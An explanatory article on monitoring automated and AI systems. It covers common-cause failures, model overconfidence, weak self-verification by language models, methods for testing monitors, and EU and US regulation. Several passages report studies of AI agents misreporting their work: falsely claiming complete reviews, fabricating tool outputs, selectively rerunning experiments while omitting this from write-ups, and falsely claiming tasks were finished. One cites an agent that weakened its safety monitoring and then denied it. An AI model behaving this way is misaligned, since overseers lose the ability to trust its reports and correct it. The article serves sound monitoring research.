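OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's use of agents in its own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without human help on 79% of assignments to monitor training runs for problems and 25% of assignments to write the code that runs and serves models. The Rundown AI notes that the success charts in an earlier OpenAI report left out uncertain outcomes. If these figures also leave them out, the omission would matter a great deal for monitoring.

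A single success rate also doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed detections. Suppose two agents each make 1,000 checks, 50 of which involve a real problem. An agent that detected all 50 problems and raised 210 false alarms would be right 79% of the time, and so would a useless agent that missed all 50 and raised 160 false alarms. None of these accounts from Anthropic, OpenAI or Congdon includes a false alarm rate or the share of real problems that the agents missed.

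Independent tests suggest that false alarms are the greater weakness. In *Towards Context-Aware Cloud Anomaly Detection* (2025), general-purpose language models detected 87.1% of faults in cloud systems on average, but also flagged 62.6% of normal cases. An agent built for the task flagged 12.9% of normal cases. Even at that rate, 1,000 checks that included ten real faults would produce about 128 false alarms. The test deliberately included normal cases that looked suspicious, so routine operation might produce fewer.

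*SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an agent that investigates security alerts, using 794 cases based on real incidents. The agent recognised 97.1% of the true alerts but rejected only 73.4% of the false ones, within the 70 to 80% range the paper gives for human analysts. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a test of fault diagnosis with 754 cases, found that a correct final answer does not show that an agent traced the failure or gathered the evidence to confirm it. All three tests predate the models in use by late 2026, which may perform better.

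Many companies that use such agents do not know how well the agents work. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff by Splunk, which sells monitoring software. Of those surveyed, 62% frequently used agents to diagnose system failures, and 56% had no way to measure the quality of the agents' work. Many said their systems recovered faster with agents, but 14% said recovery had become slower.

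## Why a system is an unreliable judge of itself

A monitor can work as designed and still miss a failure, because whatever caused the failure can also affect the monitor. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If mud covers a delivery robot's only camera, the robot may go to the wrong door, and a monitor that checks the door with the same camera will miss the mistake.

### How shared causes add up

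Suppose a robot has a dangerous failure on one delivery in 1,000, and its monitor misses 1% of those failures for unrelated reasons. One delivery in 100,000 then has an undetected failure. If some failures also blind the monitor, the calculation becomes:

**undetected failures = failure rate × (shared + (1 − shared) × miss rate)**

Here "shared" is the proportion of failures that also blind the monitor. If that proportion is a tenth, the rate of undetected failures is 0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 11 in 100,000 deliveries. A fleet that makes 10,000 deliveries a day would then have about one undetected failure a day instead of one every ten days.

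| Failures that also blind the monitor | Undetected per 100,000 deliveries, if the monitor misses 1% of the rest | If it misses 0.1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5% | 6 | 5.1 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 10.1 |

If a tenth of a system's failures have causes that also stop its monitor from detecting them, making the monitor ten times as good at detecting the rest barely reduces the number of undetected failures. Halving the proportion of failures with such shared causes almost halves that number.

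In November 2008, a shared cause disabled two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A320 during a test flight off Perpignan, France. These sensors measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. According to the 2010 report by the French accident investigator, the BEA, water had entered the two sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier. The water froze in flight and fixed both sensors at nearly the same angle. The flight computers compared the three readings and rejected the one that differed, which was the only correct one. When the crew slowed the aircraft to demonstrate its automatic stall protection, the system did not activate. All seven people aboard died.

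### Confident mistakes

The tendency of models to become overconfident in unfamiliar conditions comes partly from the way they calculate confidence. A typical classifier gives each possible answer a score. With two answers, its confidence is:

**confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))**

When a model chooses between two classes, its confidence depends on the gap between their scores. In many neural networks, the scores follow straight lines far from the training data, so the gap keeps growing as inputs move further away. If the most extreme training images have a gap of 3, the model's confidence there is 95%. An image three times as far out could have a gap of 9 and a confidence of 99.99%, although the model was trained on nothing like it.

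Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that, for a common type of network, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives the network's confidence towards 100%. Real camera images have a limited range of brightness, so this only partly explains overconfidence. In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune generated images that looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but a leading classifier labelled them as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. They designed the images to raise the classifier's confidence, so the experiment doesn't show how often such errors occur in normal use.

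A system can also misjudge its own performance on ordinary photographs. When Rahman and colleagues moved their larger object detector from the BDD road images it was trained on to the KITTI collection, its accuracy score fell from 0.50 to 0.26, and its average confidence was a poor guide to which frames it handled worst.

### Faults hidden by compensation

A controller that corrects for a fault can hide it until the controller reaches its limit. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outermost right engine lost power. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level by applying more and more correction as the aircraft slowed, while the crew concentrated on the engine and the falling speed. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and dived more than 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot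 had masked the approaching loss of control.

Retries have the same effect. Suppose a delivery robot meets one awkward kerb on each of its 50 daily deliveries and gives up after three failed attempts to climb it. If the attempts fail independently, wear on the wheels has these effects:

| Chance that an attempt fails | Kerbs needing a second attempt per day | Deliveries lost at kerbs per day |
|---|---|---|
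| 10% | 5 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 10 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 20 | 3.2 |

When the chance of a failed attempt doubles from 10% to 20%, the robot loses only one extra delivery every three days, which would be hard to notice among its usual failures. But it needs five more second attempts every day. A monitor should therefore track how much effort the system needs to succeed, such as the number of retries or how close a controller is to its limit. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2025, when Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes helped it pass tests despite a fault.

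### Alerts that cannot sound

An operator who sees no alert cannot tell whether the system is healthy or the alert is broken. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to display an "AOA Disagree" alert if the readings from its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

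The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that the alert did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing had discovered the error in 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020, but did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after a crash.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew with a newly installed angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees. The crew landed safely but had no "AOA Disagree" alert to report to maintenance staff. The same aircraft crashed the next day, killing all 189 people aboard. In its 2019 report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed the missing alert as a contributing factor because the alert could have helped engineers identify the bad sensor. The alert might not have prevented the crash by itself, because it would not have stopped the flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose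 down in response to the faulty readings.

An operator's display can reduce this risk by showing which alerts are unavailable and when each one last passed a test. Staff can also deliberately cause a fault to check that the alert appears.

AI agents have a similar problem when a software tool fails without reporting an error. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents stated a value the tool had not returned, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated the failure. Adding a sentence to the agents' instructions that named a failure state cut the rate roughly tenfold.

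### When acting on alerts changes the data

A successful alert can look false afterwards, because people act on it and prevent the harm. Suppose the delivery company's monitor reports suspected brake faults in 20 robots. Technicians find and repair 15 real faults, and none of the 20 robots has an accident. If the company judges the monitor only by accidents, all 20 alerts will look false.

Training a new model on such records can teach it that a danger sign is harmless. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model, trained on hospital records, that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Doctors knew these patients were in danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home might have denied patients with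 asthma the care that had kept them alive.

The company can avoid some of this by recording what the technicians found as well as what happened afterwards. For faults that cause only late deliveries, it could also leave a small random share of alerts unanswered and see how many of those robots fail. It can't safely do this for brake faults. According to Rao and colleagues, capturing the feedback loops between people and AI systems is one of the unsolved problems of monitoring.

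### Asking language models whether they will succeed

With a language model, the operator can simply ask how likely the task is to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 programming tasks. Three models attempted the tasks, and separate agents running the same models estimated the chance of success. The table gives the average estimates:

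| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before starting | Estimate after seeing the solution | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Overconfidence alone would be fairly easy to correct. If solutions with an estimate of 73% succeed 35% of the time, the operator can treat 73% as 35%. But these estimates also did little to separate good solutions from bad ones. When the models had seen the solution, their ranking scores were 0.51 to 0.58, barely better than random guessing. The scores were slightly higher before any work began, at 0.53 to 0.64, perhaps because seeing plausible-looking code made the models more confident, although the difference could be due to chance.

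Telling the models to look for bugs lowered every model's average estimate. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally for good and bad solutions, so the instruction added no useful information. The other two models' estimates fell further for bad solutions, but with only 100 tasks, that difference could be due to chance.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested was overconfident, though most could tell easy tasks from hard ones better than chance. In one experiment, they offered each model nine programming contracts in turn, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models could solve about half the tasks and saw the results of their earlier attempts. All of them remained overconfident, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half and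 earning more. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

Barkan and colleagues also asked models to estimate their chance of success after every step of 499 longer programming tasks. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident, with its average estimate falling from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. But the estimate fell slightly more on successful attempts than on failed ones, so a falling estimate did not indicate failure.

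Asking a system about a specific case may be more useful than asking about its general ability. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill at a task did not reliably predict their success. But in many tasks the models were more accurate on cases where they gave probabilities closer to 0 or 1, which could help an operator decide when not to rely on an answer.

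### Checking their own answers

A model that checks its own answer may repeat a mistake it made the first time. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, asked six models questions about medical images, then asked each model in a fresh conversation whether its answer was right. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were.

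Hiding the original answer and asking again did not solve the problem. In 79% of cases where the first answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. In the earlier formula, this means about four fifths of failures also prevented the monitor from detecting them, rather than a tenth.

A narrower check worked better. Jin and colleagues identified a visible detail that would distinguish the original answer from an alternative, then had the model look for that detail without seeing either answer. An early version caught 24% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also rejected 12% of the correct ones. The six models tested were small, so these rates may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

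A model may miss errors because it does not use knowledge it already has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 models, the models were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89.3%.

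Presenting errors to a model as someone else's may help much less when the model made them itself. When Tsui did this with errors that models had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that self-checks were 70 to 87% accurate overall, but that models became worse at recognising correct answers over successive rounds of checking.

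### Reports of work that was not done

Agents also make false statements about what they have already done. An operator can check these statements against a record of the agents' actions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code for a payments service. Each collection was small enough for every model to process in full, and the agents were free to report that they had not read everything. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

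Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of the final reports from those incomplete runs, 80.4% were misleading, with 52.8% falsely claiming a complete review and 27.5% not disclosing the unread files. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% to 96% across models.

The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read every file. Reading less would lead an agent to miss more, but a manager who saw only the final reports could not tell which reviews were incomplete. Another language model classified the reports, so some labels may be wrong, but the count of unread files came directly from the agents' records.

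Research reports can mislead in a similar way. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips to invent a better training method. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the improvement from a recent method developed by humans, and Fable 5's brought no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which let chance make their methods look better. If chance typically moves a score by one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high.

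The models' records show that they had recognised this problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. According to ABC News, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

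### Training a model to judge itself better

These weaknesses are not fixed, because training on real outcomes can improve a model's estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to state the probability that it would complete its task. After each attempt, the agent received a reward for the accuracy of each estimate:

**reward = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²**

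The reward depends on how an agent's stated confidence compares with the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time earns the highest average reward by stating 30% confidence, so the rule discourages overconfidence. In a simulated household, training reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.42 to below 0.12.

The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell good attempts at the same task from bad ones, which monitoring work in progress requires. In separate tests on recorded attempts, output length and step count predicted success at least as well as the agent's trained confidence in two of three environments. The robot failure detectors described earlier had a similar weakness, since elapsed time alone often predicted failure as well as they did.

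Other work also suggests that models hold useful information that their stated confidence leaves out. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that a small model's internal numbers predicted the results of its self-checks better than its stated confidence did. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training small models to check their own solutions also made them better at checking other models' solutions. A trained checker can still share the original model's errors, so training does not replace independent evidence.

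### Making the monitor more independent

Adding a different kind of sensor removes some shared causes of failure, but the two sensors may still share a battery, a computer or the weather. If their readings disagree, the monitor may have no way to determine which is right. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but if one cause affects two of the three, as on the Perpignan flight, the two faulty sensors can outvote the correct one.

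A monitor with a different design may avoid the original system's mistakes, but separate designers often find the same cases difficult. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The researchers ran every version on a million test cases. At least two versions failed on 1,255 of those cases, about ten times as many as expected if the versions had failed independently.

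Even so, Knight and Leveson's figures imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would have failed about 19 times less often, on average, than a single version. But it would be a mistake to multiply error rates as if the failures were independent. If two monitors each miss 1% of failures and their misses are independent, 1 failure in 10,000 gets past both. If they share a tenth of their misses, about 11 do.

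Agreement between language models is weak evidence of success. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the three models' predictions before starting agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. Instructions to look for bugs reduced agreement to 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct.

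An outside monitor can provide evidence that does not come from the system itself. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had four models write code for mechanical parts, such as a plate with holes in specified places. When the models worked without feedback, 14.1% of attempts produced a valid-looking part that the model marked as finished but that failed at least one requirement. The rate fell to 3.2% when a separate program measured each part and the model had to receive the measurements of its final design before it could mark the work as finished.

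Requiring the models to look at the measurements mattered more than making the measurements available. When the models received the same kind of feedback but could declare an unmeasured final design finished, they had 14 of these silent failures in 156 attempts, compared with five under the stricter rule. The outside check also had gaps, since a monitor can detect only what its designers thought to measure. When Rodrigues and colleagues tightened the check and regraded 519 attempts, 18 changed from pass to fail.

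A simpler monitor can also outperform a more capable one. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that falsely claimed to have completed tasks, such as issuing a refund. Language models judging the agents' work had ranking scores of at most 0.65, even with the full task requirements, partly because confident closing messages misled them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks absent from its training. When people reviewed the same number of flagged cases, the classifier found four to eight times as many false claims as the best language-model judge.

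The classifier's advantage seems to have come from training on real outcomes, since a more complex neural network with the same training performed about as well. Its simplicity made it faster and easier to inspect. However, the classifier relied on patterns in the agents' wording. If a software update changed that wording, the classifier could become less accurate even if the agents failed just as often, and the company would have to check new outcomes to find out.

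## Testing the monitor before relying on it

A monitor needs its own tests, because without them operators may not discover its blind spots until it misses a real failure. Before seeing any test results, whoever approves the monitor should write down what it must achieve, since it is tempting to adjust the standard to fit the results.

### Requirements as numbers

Nobody can test a requirement such as "detect poor performance promptly". A testable requirement states the kind of degradation, the smallest size that matters, the time limit and the highest acceptable miss rate. The delivery company might choose these:

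| Degradation | Smallest size that counts | Time limit for the alert | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerb detection weakens | Range falls below 2 metres | 1 second, to the planner | 1% |
| Robot gets stuck on a road | No progress | 30 seconds, to the operator | 1% |
| One robot's deliveries fail | Rate jumps from 2% to 30% | 50 deliveries | 5% |
| The whole fleet declines | Rate rises from 2% to 3%, at any speed | 7 days after it reaches 3% | 5% |

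An alert that comes after the time limit counts as a miss. The company needs to know how often this happens, because an average delay can hide some very slow detections. For the robot with the loose camera, the CUSUM test described earlier takes 20 deliveries on average. It takes more than 50 deliveries at most 4% of the time, so it meets the third requirement.

The company also needs a limit on false alarms, such as one per operator per shift across all detectors. Stating the limit per robot can be misleading, because even one false alarm per robot per month would give each operator about 1.7 a day if four operators shared 200 robots. Real and false alerts together must also stay within the alarm-rate targets discussed earlier.

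### How satellite navigation states its requirements

Aviation has a well-established way of writing such requirements for satellite navigation, where an undetected position error could lead an aircraft into the ground. It uses three numbers:

- The alert limit is the largest position error allowed without an alert.
- The time to alert is the longest allowed delay between the error passing that limit and the alert.
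- The integrity risk is the highest allowed probability that the error passes the limit and no alert comes in time.

The International Civil Aviation Organization publishes values for each phase of flight in Annex 10 to its founding convention. They include:

| Phase of flight | Alert limit, horizontal | Alert limit, vertical | Time to alert | Integrity risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over an ocean | 7.4 km | None | 5 minutes | 1 in 10 million per hour |
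| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | None | 10 seconds | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Approach with vertical guidance (APV-I) | 40 m | 50 m | 10 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach |

The limits tighten as the aircraft nears the ground, where there is less room for error and less time to correct it. A separate continuity requirement limits how often the service may fail during an operation, including through false alerts. Without it, a receiver could meet the integrity requirement by raising an alert on every approach.

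A receiver in flight can't measure its true error, so it calculates a protection level, which is a distance the error should almost never exceed. It warns the crew if this distance is larger than the alert limit.

Engineers can't verify a risk of 1 in 10 million per hour by waiting for failures, so they split it into parts. For receivers that check satellites against each other, they traditionally assumed one dangerous satellite fault per 10,000 hours and allowed the receiver to miss one fault in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 1 in 10 million per hour that a dangerous fault occurs and the receiver misses it.

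The delivery company can do the same. Suppose it accepts one undetected position error of more than half a metre in every million deliveries, or one every 100 days. Proving this directly would take about 300 days without an undetected error that large. But if errors of that size occur on one delivery in 10,000, the monitor meets the target by missing fewer than 1% of them, which the company can test. The tests must include faults that both cause a position error and disable the monitor, because leaving out these common-cause failures would make the result too optimistic.

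### Replays, injected faults and artificial drift

The approval procedure has five tests:

| Test | In the delivery fleet | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Feed the monitor recordings of past incidents and ordinary days | Alerts in time for the incidents, few on ordinary days |
| Abrupt faults | Loosen a camera, jam a wheel, cover a lens | An alert within the time limit |
| Artificial drift | Raise the failure rate in old records from 2% to 3% over a day, ten days, 100 days and a year | An alert within a week of reaching 3% |
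| Lost inputs | Unplug a sensor, freeze its last reading, stop the monitor | An alert that monitoring has failed |
| Operator drill | Send a realistic alert without notice | The right response before the deadline |

Replaying past incidents is the cheapest test, but the company should keep some of them out of the monitor's development, or the test will only show that the monitor recognises cases it was built around. Old records can also show that a monitor performs worse in a new place. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked a widely used sepsis alert against the records of 38,455 hospital stays. Its ranking score (AUC) was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 its developer had reported. At the alert level they tested, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all stays.

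Past incidents include only the failures that someone noticed, so the company also needs to cause some deliberately. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues tested a monitor this way in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020). They trained it on camera images of normal driving, and it raised an alert when new images looked too unfamiliar. They then added conditions such as rain, fog, snow and darkness to a driving simulator until the simulated cars began to crash or leave the road. The monitor predicted 77% of these failures, up to six seconds ahead. That warning is useful, but the 23% miss rate is far above the 1% that the delivery company wants for its most dangerous faults.

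The choice of faults matters as much as their number. In 2019 Saurabh Jha and colleagues injected faults into two automated driving systems in simulation. Several weeks of random faults caused no dangerous situations. When the researchers used a model of the car and its surroundings to choose faults, they found 561 dangerous ones in under four hours. A monitor could easily pass a test made up of random faults that do no harm.

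In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann use a similar idea for an uncrewed aircraft that steers itself along a runway by camera. Their software runs the aircraft in a simulator, estimates the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and concentrates further tests near it. The results help engineers set the rules for a monitor that switches between two neural networks, or to a simpler fallback if neither is good enough.

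One of the two networks had a small bias when the aircraft was on one side of the centre line, and the other made substantial errors when it was far from the line on the other side. Both still steered the aircraft satisfactorily because the controller tolerated their errors. The company therefore needs to test the whole robot as well as its parts, or it may set a monitor to raise alerts about harmless errors.

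To create artificial drift, the company can take records from a healthy period and change about 1% of the successful deliveries, chosen at random, to failures, which raises the failure rate from 2% to 3%. Increasing the share gradually simulates a slow decline. The company needs to test several speeds because a monitor with a 30-day moving baseline may easily detect a rise that happens in one day but miss the same rise spread over a year.

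The size of the change matters too. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) altered sets of test images in many ways, such as adding noise or removing part of one category, and varied how many images they changed. The best method overall compared a classifier's outputs on the old and new images. Small changes, and changes to only a tenth of the images, generally took far more images to detect. Real failures also cluster on wet days, a pattern that random changes to old records leave out, so the company should add drift to records from bad weather as well as good.

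### Why it takes 300 faults

Suppose the company injects 100 faults and the monitor detects them all. This doesn't show that it misses fewer than 1%, because a monitor that misses exactly 1% would pass the same test 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The probability of detecting *n* independent faults in a row is:

**chance of passing = (1 − miss rate)ⁿ**

A monitor with a 1% miss rate has a less than 5% chance of detecting 299 faults without a miss. So if a monitor detects about 300 faults without a miss, either its miss rate is below 1% or it was lucky in a way that happens less than one time in 20. This is what 95% confidence means here. Dividing three by the target miss rate gives the approximate number of faults needed, which is 60 for a 5% miss rate and 3,000 for 0.1%.

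The company can allow some misses, but it should decide how many before the test begins. To support the same claim, it needs 473 faults if it allows one miss and 628 if it allows two. A monitor's true miss rate has to be well below 1% for it to have a good chance of passing. At a rate of 0.5%, it will detect 299 faults in a row only about 22% of the time. At 0.1%, it will do so 74% of the time.

The calculation covers only the kinds of fault in the test, in the proportions tested. If the company injects 30 faults of each of ten kinds and the monitor detects all 300, the result supports an overall miss rate below 1% for that mixture. For any single kind, the 30 detections support only a miss rate below about 10%. If the test leaves out a kind of fault that the monitor can never detect, and that kind causes 5% of real failures, the monitor will miss at least 5% of failures despite its perfect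 test result.

The faults also have to be independent. Replaying one recording 300 times mostly repeats a single test. Tests chosen to find weaknesses, as in He and Schumann's work, are not a random sample, so their miss rate may differ considerably from the rate in service. The company could first use targeted tests to find and correct weaknesses, then run 300 new tests that resemble real use. These would take about 15 hours if each lasted about three minutes, as He and Schumann's simulated runs did.

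### Cutting inputs and drilling operators

Testers can cut the monitor's inputs to see whether it reports its own failure. They should also repeat old readings, replace them with zeros and give them the wrong timestamps. A frozen signal is harder to detect than a missing one, and more dangerous, because the last camera image or temperature still looks valid. In each case, the operator's screen should show that monitoring has stopped, and the robot should treat the missing status messages as a fault. Stopping the monitor program itself tests whether something outside it raises the alert.

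An alert must also work for the people who receive it. For airliners, the FAA's *Demonstrating Compliance for Alerts* (2013) calls for pilots with varied backgrounds and expertise to evaluate alerts, singly and in combination, through the appropriate phases of flight. These evaluations cover workload, potential for error and confusion, and what happens when the alerting system itself fails. Laboratories and simulators can supply much of the evidence, but some elements may need a test in the actual aircraft. The manufacturer's own evaluation counts towards approval but is not enough by itself.

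Operators pay more attention when they expect a test, so some drills should be unannounced. Expectation had a large effect in a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in which volunteers searched cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. For this reason, airports run unannounced drills with a system called threat image projection, which inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screener that the threat was fake.

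The delivery company could send each of its four operators a simulated alert every two weeks. The first 59 alerts would take about seven months. If the operators answer all of them in time, the company can be 95% confident that they respond late to fewer than 5% of such alerts. These drills should never move a real robot, and the system should cancel a drill at once if a real emergency arises. Drills take operators' time, so they count towards the number of alerts per shift.

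Testing the monitor and the operator separately can make the whole system look better than it is. If the monitor detects 99% of faults in time and operators respond in time to 95% of its alerts, only about 94% of faults get a timely response. Some faults are hard for both, which could make the combined figure worse. At least some drills should begin with a fault in a robot on a closed course and end only when the operator has made the robot safe.

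### Silent trials

Before operators start receiving its alerts, a monitor can run beside the system and record each alert it would have raised. Staff then compare the record with what happened. Nobody has acted on these alerts, so a correct one can't look false because someone prevented the failure. Staff should also check a random sample of robots that drew no alert.

A silent trial is the best way to measure false alarms because it uses real conditions. With four operators, 30 days cover 120 shifts. If the limit is one false alarm per operator per shift, the company can be 95% confident of meeting it only if the trial produces about 100 or fewer. This assumes that false alarms occur independently. If a few wet days cause most of them, 30 days is too short. A trial in June also can't show how often false alarms will occur in December.

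While the company tests the new monitor without alerting operators, somebody still has to check its reports of some faults, such as a robot's brakes failing. The company can send these alerts to a separate reviewer and keep all existing protections in place. This doesn't test how operators respond to live alerts, so it makes sense to introduce those at one depot first.

### Keeping the approval valid

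A monitor that passed every test can still stop working later. Staff should regularly send a test alert from a robot, over the network, to the operator's screen and the supervisor's phone. The right interval depends on how long the company can tolerate a broken alert path. On average, a break occurs halfway between two tests:

**share of time broken ≈ breaks per year × days between tests ÷ 2 ÷ 365**

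If the alert path breaks unnoticed once a year and staff test it every 30 days, it will stay broken for an average of 15 days, or about 4% of the year. Testing it daily reduces this to 0.14%.

The company should also review every missed failure and every alert that an operator ignored. When a failure is missed, the monitor may not have detected the fault, the network may have lost the alert, or the alert may have come too late. Each problem has a different remedy. Ignored alerts need as much attention, because the operator may have been busy, may not have understood the alert, or may have been right to ignore it. If operators are usually right to ignore a particular alert, the problem is with the alert. The company should add every miss to the collection of incidents it replays, so that it notices if a later version of the monitor repeats the miss.

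Approval should lapse when something relevant changes, such as the robot's software, its cameras, the monitor's thresholds or the number of robots per operator. Repeating every test by hand for each small update would be slow, so the company can decide in advance which changes require which tests. The US Food and Drug Administration allows something similar for medical devices. Under its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to its AI software, how it will test them and what risks they bring. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

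### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides the duty to monitor between the provider, which develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The main duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. As of December 2026, they start on different dates:

| Article | Duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | Providers must design systems so that people can monitor them, notice anomalies and stop them | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
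| 26, deployers | Deployers must assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system as its instructions describe, and report serious incidents | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 72, post-market monitoring | Providers must collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime | 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first two from August 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The 2027 date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the 2028 date to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

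The postponement doesn't cover Article 72, which is in a different part of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats it as applicable since 2 August 2026. But Article 72's early start may have little practical effect, because the postponed part determines which systems are high-risk and sets the requirements that providers must monitor compliance with. Systems on the market before the postponed dates are also largely exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

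*Chapter IX* of the EU AI Act requires a written monitoring plan proportionate to the system's risks and, where relevant, an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems. It does not set a miss rate, time limit or frequency of checks. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template for the plan, which replaces a binding template that was due in February 2026.

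A delivery robot would probably fall under different rules, because the 2026 regulation moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery rules, including some that reflect Article 72. All of these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### American guidance on medical AI

The United States addresses how medical AI performs in use mostly through guidance rather than binding rules. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, but a gradual loss of accuracy may never cause an event that anyone can identify and report.

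In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA warned that the performance of AI-equipped medical devices may degrade over time and advised that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring it after sale (HealthExec, *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). The draft was still not final in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). FDA guidance of this kind doesn't bind manufacturers even when final.

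The FDA is still gathering ideas about methods. In 2025 it asked for comments on how to detect and manage drift, but Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the request did not signal proposed or final expectations. In August 2026 it sought views on generative AI devices, including how to monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026).

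On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. It is looking for hospitals to help develop a method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, said that buyers should agree on how to spot failures and who has the authority to withdraw a device from use.

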